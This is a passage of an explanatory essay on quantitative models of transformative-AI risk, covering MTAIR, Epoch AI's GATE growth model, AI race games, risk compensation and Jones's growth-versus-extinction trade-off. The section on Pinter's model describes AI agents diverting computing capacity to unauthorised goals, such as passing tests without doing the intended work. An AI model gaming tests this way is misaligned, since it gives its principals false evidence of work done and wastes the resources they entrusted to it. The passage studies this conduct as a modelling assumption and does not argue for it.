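This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to predict the effect of an action. Suppose that early and late dates are equally likely, and that the chance of "few breakthroughs" is 60% if HLMI comes early and 20% if it comes late. The overall chance is then 40%. A forecaster who learns that HLMI will come late should lower it to 20%. But if a government delays HLMI by restricting chip sales, the chance should stay at 40%, because the restriction doesn't change how many breakthroughs the technology needs. If an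 analyst represents the restriction by setting the date to "late", the model will give 20%. It will also give a lower chance of a sudden jump, which the analyst would wrongly attribute to the policy.

This is awkward for a model meant to help people choose between safety programmes. Some of its arrows do represent causes, such as those from successful safety research to an HLMI that accepts correction. To estimate the effect of an action, an analyst would need to remove the arrows into the variable the action sets and check that every arrow leading from it to the outcome is causal, but the diagrams do not mark which arrows are causal.

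A smaller problem is that the software's diagrams can be misread. Boxes with bold outlines are modules, and names in italics belong to "alias" nodes, which are copies of nodes from elsewhere that make a diagram easier to read. When one module contains an alias from another, the software can draw a two-headed arrow between them, although influence runs in only one direction. The underlying graph has no loops, so the model leaves out feedback such as early AI raising GDP, which would pay for more hardware.

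### Analytica or a Bayesian network

The team built the model in Analytica, commercial software for drawing and calculating decision models. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the team had not used a large Bayesian network. A team member replied that there were few other good options, that he already knew the program, and that the company that makes it was supportive.

He also objected to Bayesian networks because experts must supply many probabilities and most variables must be divided into a few discrete levels. As far as he knew, no software for them let builders leave parts undefined until later, which mattered because the map was still unfinished. The builder also has to assert that certain variables are independent given others, and if one of those claims turns out to be wrong, large parts of the network need redoing.

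The reader answered that the graph would become a Bayesian network anyway once the team added conditional probabilities. The team member disagreed. Analytica can connect variables with formulas and hold different versions of a variable for different experts' views, and he said its variables did not need to be conditionally independent.

If each variable depends only on its parents and its own separate random draw, a missing arrow implies the same independence whether the builder writes a formula or fills in a table. A formula can be shorter and easier to change, but it does not make a wrong assumption of independence harmless. The builder can remove that assumption only by adding the missing arrow or letting the variables share a source of randomness.

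The team member acknowledged that Analytica, unlike a Bayesian network, cannot pass evidence backwards along the arrows. With Monte Carlo simulation alone, an analyst can approximate this by keeping only the runs that end in catastrophe, but if 1% of runs do, 10,000 runs leave just 100 to study.

### How much the team quantified

In 2021 the quantitative part was still largely in the planning phase. The team had the classifier described above and an unreleased dashboard for entering numbers. Many other relationships had only been planned. For example, the team intended to represent the growth rate after HLMI with a distribution covering several orders of magnitude.

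The fullest calculation in the 2021 posts treats HLMI as one more ambitious scientific project. The team's examples were nuclear energy and the internet, which succeeded, and a cure for cancer, which has not. Together they had two successes in about 88 years of combined effort, or 2.3% a year. The chance of success should fall as a project continues without result, because the project is evidently hard, so the team used the formula 1/(*Y* + *m*). *Y* is the number of years of unsuccessful work, and *m* is set to 44 so that the chance of having succeeded reaches 50% after 44 years, the time implied by the original rate. Counting from the start of AI research in 1956, the chance of HLMI in 2022 was 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9%. A second comparison, with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, gave 0.3%.

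The team called its list of projects dubious and offered the numbers as a sketch. The formula also does not depend on what AI systems can do, so it again gives 0.9% for 2026, despite the progress since 2022. Progress can affect the forecast only through the module's other two methods, so the result would depend heavily on how much weight each method receives.

As of December 2021, the team had not yet consulted outside experts in a structured way, and Cottier, Eth and Martin wrote that plans for elicitation were tentative. The team had tried some methods on its own members, beginning with exercises on how people understood the terms. In June 2022, the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* described an "initial software-based implementation" that can incorporate probability estimates. Neither the abstract nor the 2021 posts give a probability of catastrophe, so MTAIR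 is better evidence about how disputes connect than about how large the risk is.

The project also received little public feedback, though it had hoped to learn from it. About four years after publication, Manheim's eight-part series had 26 comments on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, and four of the parts had none. This count leaves out comments on the larger forum LessWrong, where the posts also appeared. One admirer there called the series underrated and thought this was because it was long, dense and mostly a summary of other people's arguments.

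Access was another obstacle. Editing the full model required an expensive Analytica licence, and one reader could not find a picture of the whole graph with legible labels in the posts or the 2022 report. The approach has at least one successor, the 2025 thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

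## Simulating AI development and the economy together

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) supplies the economic detail that MTAIR's map lacks. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates how much the world invests in AI instead of taking that figure as an input. Investment pays for computing power, which automates work and raises output, and part of that output pays for more computing power. Three modules make up this loop, and *GATE* presents the first as one that other modellers could use on its own.

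### From money to effective compute

The first module turns spending into effective compute, which is the computing power of the world's AI chips (*Q*) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them (*S*). *Q* is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips can perform in a year. *S* starts at 1 in 2025. Unlike better hardware, which improves only the chips that people buy afterwards, better software also improves every chip already installed.

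Research raises both kinds of efficiency. For hardware, *H* is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and

growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *X*^*λ*

Here *X* is yearly spending on research, and *θ* is a constant that makes the formula match current progress. *λ* measures how much extra spending helps, and *φ* measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. Software follows the same formula with its own values. With the default *λ* of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Progress also slows to nothing as efficiency nears a ceiling, which by default is 100,000 times today's level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

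Buying chips quickly costs extra, because factories take years to build. GATE represents this with

spending = *V* / (*χa*) × [(1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1]

where *V* is the price of replacing all existing AI chips and *x* is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock. The delay *a* is 2 years, and *χ*, which is 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost of haste rises. About 30% of the stock wears out each year. The documented starting stock is 10^28 FLOP a year and a dollar buys 10^18, so *V* is $10 billion. Spending $200 billion in a year would then add 128% to the stock, and spending $25 trillion would add about 545%. The second buyer pays 125 times as much for about four times the chips.

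These starting values fit together poorly. The $200 billion is GATE's estimate of what AI companies invested in 2024, and it is 20 times the assumed value of all existing AI chips. GATE starts from published estimates that put the stock of chips at 10^29 FLOP a year or more, and divides them by ten because not all of that capacity is available for AI training, but it does not reduce the spending to match.

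### From effective compute to automated work

The second module divides effective compute between training new AI systems and running existing ones (inference). Training determines which tasks AI can do, while inference determines how many copies can do them. More inference can also extend a system's abilities by letting it work on a problem for longer. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in inference raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of 10^5 times more inference. If *M* is the effective compute used so far on the largest training run, the best achievable capability *E* is therefore *M* × 10^2.5 (about 316*M*).

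The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, starts at 10%. It stays there until *E* passes a threshold *B*, and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale until *E* reaches *T*, the amount needed to automate everything:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log *E* − log *B*) / (log *T* − log *B*)

The default for *T* is 10^36.5 FLOP. GATE sets *B* through the "FLOP gap" between *B* and *T*, which is 55% of the distance on the logarithmic scale from the largest training run at the start (5 × 10^25 FLOP) to *T*. That puts *B* at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond *B* automates another 15% of tasks.

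GATE counts AI labour in "digital workers", each able to do as much of a task as one person. The tasks have an index *i* from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). One digital worker on task *i* needs this much effective compute per year:

max(1, *F*/*M*)² × 10^(15 + 9*i*)

*F* is the training compute at which the task becomes fully learnable. If the largest training run has reached *F*, the first factor is 1. If it used only a tenth of *F*, the task costs 100 times as much to run.

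### From automated work to output

The third module is a standard growth model with digital workers added. Output *Y* depends on a constant level of technology *A*, combined labour *W* and physical capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *W*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

Users can add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, but by default it has no effect. To calculate *W*, GATE adds the human and digital workers on each task, raises each total to the power *ρ*, takes the average over all tasks and raises it to the power 1/*ρ*. Because *ρ* is negative (−0.65), the tasks with the fewest workers limit how much the others add to *W*, which economists call a Baumol effect. If a third of tasks suddenly had unlimited labour, *W* would rise 1.9-fold if people stayed in their old jobs, or 2.8-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks, as GATE assumes by default.

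Each year's output goes to consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. Spending on the last three feeds back into the first module.

### The planner and its doubts

Nobody in GATE competes or sets prices. A single "social planner" chooses how to divide output and compute in every year so as to maximise

the sum over time of e^(−(*β* − *g*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*)

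where *c* is consumption per person, *t* is the number of years from the start and *g* is population growth, 0.25% a year. The discount rate *β* is 5%, so consumption next year counts for about 5% less than consumption now. The parameter *η*, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The computer starts from a guess at all the yearly choices and improves it step by step. It normally looks 160 years ahead and displays the first 80.

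By default, the planner knows the whole future, including that every task can eventually be automated. Two optional add-ons weaken this assumption. The first covers research spillovers, the benefits of a discovery that go to people who did not pay for it. Because of spillovers, companies spend less on research than would be best for society. To reflect this, the add-on divides the value the planner places on each research dollar by a "wedge", set to 8 by default. According to *GATE*, the planner is mistaken, and research turns out better than it expected. Epoch AI's documentation says the wedge also lowers the real benefit to society. Anyone comparing results with and without the wedge needs to know which description is correct.

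The second add-on concerns investors who doubt that AI can do everything. In Epoch AI's example, investors put a 50% chance on AI stalling at half of all tasks, 30% on a limit of 80%, and 20% on full automation. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility. The paper's formula then gives 60% and 40% for the other two, while the documentation splits the lost 50% equally between them to get 55% and 45%. More importantly, the most optimistic possibility on the list always turns out to be true. The add-on therefore shows the effects of investors doubting something that will happen, and leaves out worlds in which the doubters are right.

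### One year round the loop

A hand calculation with the default values shows how the modules connect. Suppose the planner spends $200 billion on hardware in the first year and splits effective compute equally between training and inference.

1. After purchases and wear, the stock of chips roughly doubles to 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year.
2. Software improves by 70%, which makes effective compute 3.4 × 10^28.
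3. Half of this goes into training. The largest run grows about 340-fold to 1.7 × 10^28, and the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 12.6%.
4. The newly automated tasks are still expensive to run, at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP a year per digital worker. The other half of the compute supports some 36 million of them, equal to 1% of the human workforce.
5. Combined labour rises by 1% and output by 0.65%, or about $0.7 trillion a year.
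6. The planner divides the larger output again, and each dollar now buys 27.5% more computing power.

Step 3 is possible because the largest training run at the start used only 0.5% of a year's compute. A planner can put half of the world's AI chips into one run, which no company could do.

The same arithmetic helps explain the model's very fast growth. Raising the automated share from 10% to 30% would increase output by up to half even if capital stayed the same, or up to 23% a year over two years. This increase in automation requires a training run about 14 times larger than the one in step 3. With trillions of dollars to spend, the planner can reach 30% quickly.

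### What the simulations found

When Epoch AI released *GATE* in March 2025, the model's default run immediately invested 20% of world output in AI. More generally, according to the launch announcement, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Simulated economic growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

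Three months later, two members of the team, Potlogea and Ho (2025), reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the default run reaches 23% growth in 2027 and that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would have been $25 trillion. Growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires automating about 50–70% of tasks.

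Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely, so they looked for assumptions that would make the model's predictions less extreme. They set the research wedge to 10, assumed investors saw a 50% chance that AI would stall at 30% of tasks, and stopped displaced workers from changing jobs. When AI had automated 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive around full automation. The wedge alone hardly changed investment in 2025. Adding investor doubt cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

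They take the gap between $25 trillion and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they cannot identify the gap's main cause. This evidence is weak because a model whose planner can direct the whole world's output, foresees full automation and faces no danger from AI would produce heavy spending even if real investors were behaving sensibly.

Potlogea and Ho also note that critics attack GATE from both sides. Some say it ignores robots and the slow spread of new technology, and others say it leaves out AI's effect on science. These opposing criticisms support Potlogea and Ho's advice against extreme confidence in either direction, but they do not show that GATE's numbers are close to correct, because one group may be describing a much larger error than the other.

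### Where the defaults come from

GATE's defaults range from measurements of real hardware to guesses that span many orders of magnitude.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency in 2025 | 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Wear of AI chips | 30% a year | Lifetimes of 18,688 chips in one supercomputer |
| Software progress | 70% a year | Studies of image and language models, adjusted downwards |
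| Discount rate | 5% a year | Economic literature |
| Substitution between tasks (*ρ*) | −0.65 | Estimates for whole economies, roughly averaged |
| Cost of haste (*χ*) | 4 | Judgment that chip supply is harder to expand than ordinary capital |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | The value that makes spending on computing match reality, plus a study of past automation |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | Several rough arguments with very different answers |
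| FLOP gap | 55% | Weak evidence from forecasts of automation |
| Training needed for full automation (*T*) | 10^36.5 FLOP | Comparisons with the brain and evolution by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 |

In Epoch AI's experience, the last two are among those that matter most, along with the returns to hardware and software research. In GATE, *T* can be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, and refining the discount rate could not make up for that uncertainty. With the FLOP gap at 55% and *T* at the low end of the range, the largest training run has to grow only sixfold before automation begins. It has to grow about 230-fold if *T* is at its default and 24,000-fold if *T* is at the high end.

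Cotra's estimate also means something different in GATE. GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 software. If Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, five years of progress at GATE's own rate would reduce it by a factor of about 14, but GATE uses it unchanged. GATE also applies the estimate to all economically useful work, including physical work, without accounting for the need to build robots.

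The returns to research have a similar problem. Epoch AI defines them as *λ*/*φ* and lists 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Progress can keep accelerating if this ratio stays above 1, but slows even as investment rises if it is below 1. *GATE* derives *φ* from these ratios using a *λ* of 0.4, an estimate of the returns to human labour in developing a chess program. It then lowers *λ* to 0.14, because the input in its own formula is money, without changing *φ*. Dividing the paper's final numbers gives 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, so the software ratio falls from the range where progress can accelerate to the range where it slows.

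This is an interface mismatch inside a single module. The documentation's numbers imply a *φ* for software of about 0.11, while the paper gives 0.32, and it is unclear from the two descriptions which value the online simulator uses. Either value would produce smooth and plausible charts, so a user can find the problem only by working through the derivation.

### Objections to the economics

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin each put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Fradkin doubts that housing or medical research could expand so fast, and Benzell points out that even people who mine ore by hand would have to become far more productive. They held these opinions before discussing the model in detail, but they also object to its structure. They think little justifies the curve from computing power to automation,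 on which everything else depends. They call it a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In the published model it is a straight line between two flat sections, but their objection applies to either shape.

They also doubt that one number can describe how well every pair of tasks in the economy can replace each other. For example, there is no obvious rate at which trimming hedges can substitute for driving buses. Fradkin adds that automating a task may not raise productivity much, and gives the example of their own podcast's transcript, which software now writes but which they probably wouldn't have had otherwise.

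GATE also holds *ρ* constant for decades. An AI system that handles routine work can make an experienced professional more valuable, and a later system may replace the same professional. A fixed *ρ* cannot represent this reversal, so GATE may get the order and timing of the gains wrong even if its eventual level of automation is right. *GATE* acknowledges that the relationship between human and AI labour probably changes over time. The model also leaves out new kinds of work that people might move into.

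The cost of inference also needs a better explanation. In GATE, a tenfold larger training run makes an out-of-reach task up to 100 times cheaper. But the largest AI models usually cost more per word of output than smaller ones, so a larger model would need far fewer words or attempts to achieve that saving. The paper treats this as a trade-off between training and inference, but doesn't show how the higher cost per word and the savings from fewer words or attempts balance in a typical job.

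Other omissions push the results in different directions. GATE holds technology outside AI constant, so AI cannot speed up medicine or materials science, which makes growth too slow. It has no limit on training data, which may make automation too fast. It also has no wages or interest rates, which are among the first things economists could check against real markets. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study general patterns and warns that it is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. For example, once AI can do every task, the planner stops training new systems.

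### No variable for catastrophe

GATE has no variable for catastrophe, so the planner's choices cannot cause a war, a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, and the planner never has a reason to slow down for safety. The wedge for research spillovers has the same gap, because it includes the benefits that companies ignore but not the harms. If those harms are large enough, companies may already be doing too much AI research. Potlogea and Ho concede that the case for more investment has to be weighed against these harms.

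GATE can still supply inputs to a risk model, such as the date at which AI can do a given share of work or the amount of computing power available in a crisis. A separate module would have to turn these into a probability of harm. Its builder would also need to remember that the dates come from a model with a cooperative planner, whereas in reality rival companies make the decisions.

GATE lets users estimate how much a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware would reduce growth. Since the model doesn't include any danger that these policies could reduce, every effective restriction will look like a loss, and a reader who treats the output as a full policy assessment will conclude that restrictions are always a mistake.

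### Automated research and the strength of the loop

GATE cannot represent AI systems taking over AI research. The input to its research formula is money, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. But many people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI systems will improve their own software inside a company before the rest of the economy has changed. Potlogea and Ho write that software in GATE could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by 1,000% a year.

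Much of GATE's second module comes from a model of AI takeoff that Tom Davidson published in 2023, which also ties automation to training compute. GATE's FLOP gap comes from that model, as does its figure of 5.2 for the returns to hardware research, which Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train a system that can do everything was 10^36 FLOP, close to GATE's default. This agreement adds little confidence because both numbers derive from Cotra's work.

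*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises two obstacles to an explosion. One is the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which GATE can represent through *φ*. The other is a single slow step in AI research, which GATE cannot represent because *ρ* describes how tasks combine across the whole economy, not how the steps of AI research depend on one another. To study automated research, a builder would have to replace the money in GATE's formula with human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments, and then find out how well each can substitute for the others.

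## Adding races, safety effort and incentives

GATE's planner has no rivals, and the safety specialist in the three-module example simply assumed how careful developers would be. A strategic module calculates their level of care instead. Its builder lists the actors, their options and their goals, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor could do better by changing only its own. Safety effort is then an output of the model, so it can change when a rival appears or the prize grows.

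### Racing to the precipice

Much later work on AI races follows a small model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race and builds the first AI.
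4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

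Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the expected gain is *ε* × *se*/*µ*. The cost is extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, or *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

and teams are completely safe once *µ* reaches *en*.

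If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to accept a safety level of *s* − Δ. This is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ is at most (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*.

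These are the chances of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability *µ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

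Lower enmity and a higher *µ* each reduce the risk in all three information cases. Surprisingly, ignorance is the safest case. Whether private or public capabilities are safer depends on the other two parameters. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test results for their models, which probably puts them nearer the public case.

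Adding teams usually increases the danger. With *e* and *µ* both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. With private information, adding teams can reduce the danger. When *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

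Some behavioural evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round, which a model with a single decision cannot represent.

### When better safety techniques do not reduce risk

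Armstrong and colleagues fix the rate at which teams can trade safety for an advantage in the race. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, present a tool for studying the effects of a safety breakthrough that changes this rate. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the main effect, *risk compensation*. After a breakthrough, a company could build the same system at lower risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit of the breakthrough.

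Adding a new safety technique to the race model can raise the chance of disaster, because the teams respond by taking fewer precautions. With two teams, no information, and *e* and *µ* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a technique removes a fifth of the danger at every level of precaution, the chance of disaster becomes 0.8 × (1 − *s*). Each precaution now prevents less harm, so the teams cut their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the technique removes a third of the danger, the teams drop all their precautions and the chance reaches 67%. Further improvements then reduce the risk, because the teams have no precautions left to cut, and it returns to 50% once the technique removes half the danger.

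According to Modeling Cooperation, risk increases outright only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and the rule that decides the winner has a particular mathematical form. The group considers both assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. Losing some or all of the benefit requires less restrictive conditions.

In the trade-off model, safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there, so safety research may help most with the least careful developers. However, this ignores the possibility that a safety technique also leads to new technology that moves the boundary. The theory also does not show how large risk compensation would be. *Notes on risk compensation*, which presents an economist's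 model, says that its author does not know whether to expect a large or small effect for AI.

How a technique enters the model matters as much as the size of its effect. If, in the same two-team race, the technique reduced the capability lost per unit of safety by a fifth, the teams would raise their safety level to 0.625 and the chance of disaster would fall to 37.5%. If a safety researcher reports a "20% improvement" without saying which kind, readers therefore can't tell whether it would raise or lower the chance of disaster.

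### Jones on growth and extinction

The race models calculate how much risk competitors take. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of growth. In his first model, society uses advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a risk *δ* of human extinction, so the chance of surviving is e^(−*δT*). Society should continue until

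*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, because people there value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should use AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which plays the same role as *η* in GATE. The higher *γ* is, the less extra consumption is worth to rich people. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so reaching 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. That increase takes 40 years of AI, which carry a 33% chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase is enough.

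In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest such risk worth accepting, alongside the total risk in the first model. In the near-logarithmic row, *γ* is 1 for the first model and 1.01 for the second.

| Curvature *γ* | First model: total risk at 1% a year | Second model: 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
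|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 33% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For *γ* above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk of extinction. A fall in mortality, however, does not lose its value as people get richer, because halving the death rate and risking extinction both change people's chances of being alive.

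The result is just as sensitive to *δ*. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all. Jones says that both values are "completely made up". *δ* is a fixed input in his model, but a technical or strategic module could calculate it. Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and anyone who considers extinction worse would accept less risk.

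### AI agents that respond to prices

The competitors so far have been companies, but in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), the AI systems themselves make the choices. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit, but also a "proxy score" from an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. It diverts capacity to that task until the profit lost by diverting one more unit would equal the gain in score.

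Market prices limit diversion. When agents divert more, less AI is left for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI make each remaining unit more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to real work.

Diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. The loss reduces the firm's income but not the agent's score. As a loss becomes more likely, real work is worth less to the agent relative to diversion, so the agent diverts more, which raises the probability further.

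Pinter calls the strength of this feedback Γ. It is the proportional fall in the share of profit that firms expect to keep when total diversion rises by one unit, multiplied by the extra diversion that such a fall induces after wages adjust. An initial increase of one unit therefore leads to Γ more, then Γ² more, and so on. When Γ is below 1, the total is

1 + Γ + Γ² + … = 1 / (1 − Γ)

If Γ were 0.5, the feedback would double the original increase. If Γ exceeds 1 over part of the range, several equilibria can exist. In one numerical example, the economy can settle at 3% or 87% diversion, depending on what agents expect others to do. There is also an unstable equilibrium at 35%.

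The model also bears on how much the world should invest in AI. Under Pinter's conditions for a one-sector economy, companies install too much AI capacity because each ignores its effect on wages and on the risk they all share. Potlogea and Ho drew the opposite conclusion from GATE, which leaves out that risk. But Pinter also gives a two-sector example in which one sector has too little capacity.

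To get a sense of the magnitudes, he surveyed four recent language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and questioned each of them three times. They had to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers were:

- without any common risk, agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity
- if agents diverted 10%, the chance of a common loss of at least 5% of output would be 0.5% to 2.5%
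- after such a loss, people would keep 80% to 90% of their income

Each of the twelve sets of answers gives a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1.01% and 6.63% and a chance of common loss between 0.1% and 1.33%. The multiplier ranges only from 1.004 to 1.019. In the set with the largest effect, feedback raises diversion from 6.5% to 6.63%.

The less favourable answers lead to very different results. In two of the 36 scenarios that the language models supplied, the implied probability of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also get three equilibria by combining values from the ranges in one response, although no language model had proposed that combination.

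Pinter calls the survey exploratory and warns that the low diversion is "largely an input to this exercise". He could not verify the exact versions or settings of the language models, and he had to assume several other parameters, including how quickly the proxy score loses its appeal. The answers also differed in what they counted as diversion. Some described agents that manipulate tests inside one firm, while others described actions that affect systems shared between firms. The second kind seems much more likely to cause a common loss, so two answers of 6% may refer to different dangers. The small multiplier mostly reflects the low chance and mild severity of loss in the language models' answers, which had no measurements behind them.

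### Replacing a fixed number with a game

In the three-module example, a fast handover of research to AI had a 10% chance of leading to failure. Suppose the safety specialist explains that this figure assumes a company takes no precautions, and that the risk falls linearly to zero as precautions increase to the maximum. A builder might then take the safety level of 0.5 from the two-team race above and reduce the 10% to 5%. The overall chance of failure would fall from 5.7% to 3.4%.

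This is wrong because the teams chose 0.5 in a game where having no precautions meant certain disaster. The builder has to put the specialist's risk into the game and solve it again. When having no precautions carries only a 10% risk of disaster, cutting them adds little risk and still improves a team's chance of winning. Both teams therefore choose no precautions, and the answer is 5.7% after all. They would become completely safe only if *µ* were at least 20, compared with 2 in the original game.

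The safety level, a number between 0 and 1, also has to be translated into something engineers recognise, such as months of testing or a share of computing power. The builder must decide which companies count as teams and express their differences in skill in the same units as the advantage gained from recklessness. Rivalry would probably also speed up the handover, so the race module needs an arrow to the economist's module as well as to the safety specialist's.

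*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) avoids much of this translation by building both modules around one quantity, the share of computing power that a company spends on making its AI more capable. In the technical module, a larger share brings the most advanced AI sooner. A smaller share gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also prolongs exposure to a dangerous system. In the strategic module, each company weighs the part of that danger it would bear itself against a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

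In Gan's model, if three companies race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all use the share of their computing power for research that is best for them jointly, the transition takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario. The 18 months and 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use 50% of their computing power for research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The racing result is therefore not evidence that companies will race that fast.

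The same fitting affects the explanation for the race. At a 50% share, an extra month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Companies' impatience and the danger they impose on one another justify giving up only 0.75 points of that reduction, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. But a weaker contest would produce the same speed if companies believed the danger was smaller. A modeller would need evidence of what companies believe to tell the two explanations apart. The model also holds safety effort fixed and lets companies choose only their speed, so it can't predict how much testing they will do.

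### Numbers and directions

Nobody has measured enmity or *µ*, so the 67% in the race table should not go into a risk estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that these games apply to real development only as far as their assumptions hold there, and that liability, coordination or customers' demand for reliable systems can prevent competition from reducing safety.

People usually defend the games by saying that they show the direction of an effect, such as whether a merger between two developers would raise or lower the risk. That is fair for some results. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all of Armstrong and colleagues' information cases, and the experiment on falling behind supports the idea that a weak position encourages recklessness.

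The direction of other effects is less dependable. An extra team can raise or lower the risk depending on what teams know about one another, and a better safety technique can do either depending on how the model represents it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors, and that the result also depends on how one defines safety-consciousness.

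A builder can test whether this matters by running the technical model with two versions of the strategic module that predict effects in opposite directions. If a policy reduces the risk in both, the builder can recommend it without knowing which version is right. If it reduces the risk in only one, evidence about how companies respond to one another is more useful than a better estimate of any technical parameter.

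## Settling terms and structure with specialists

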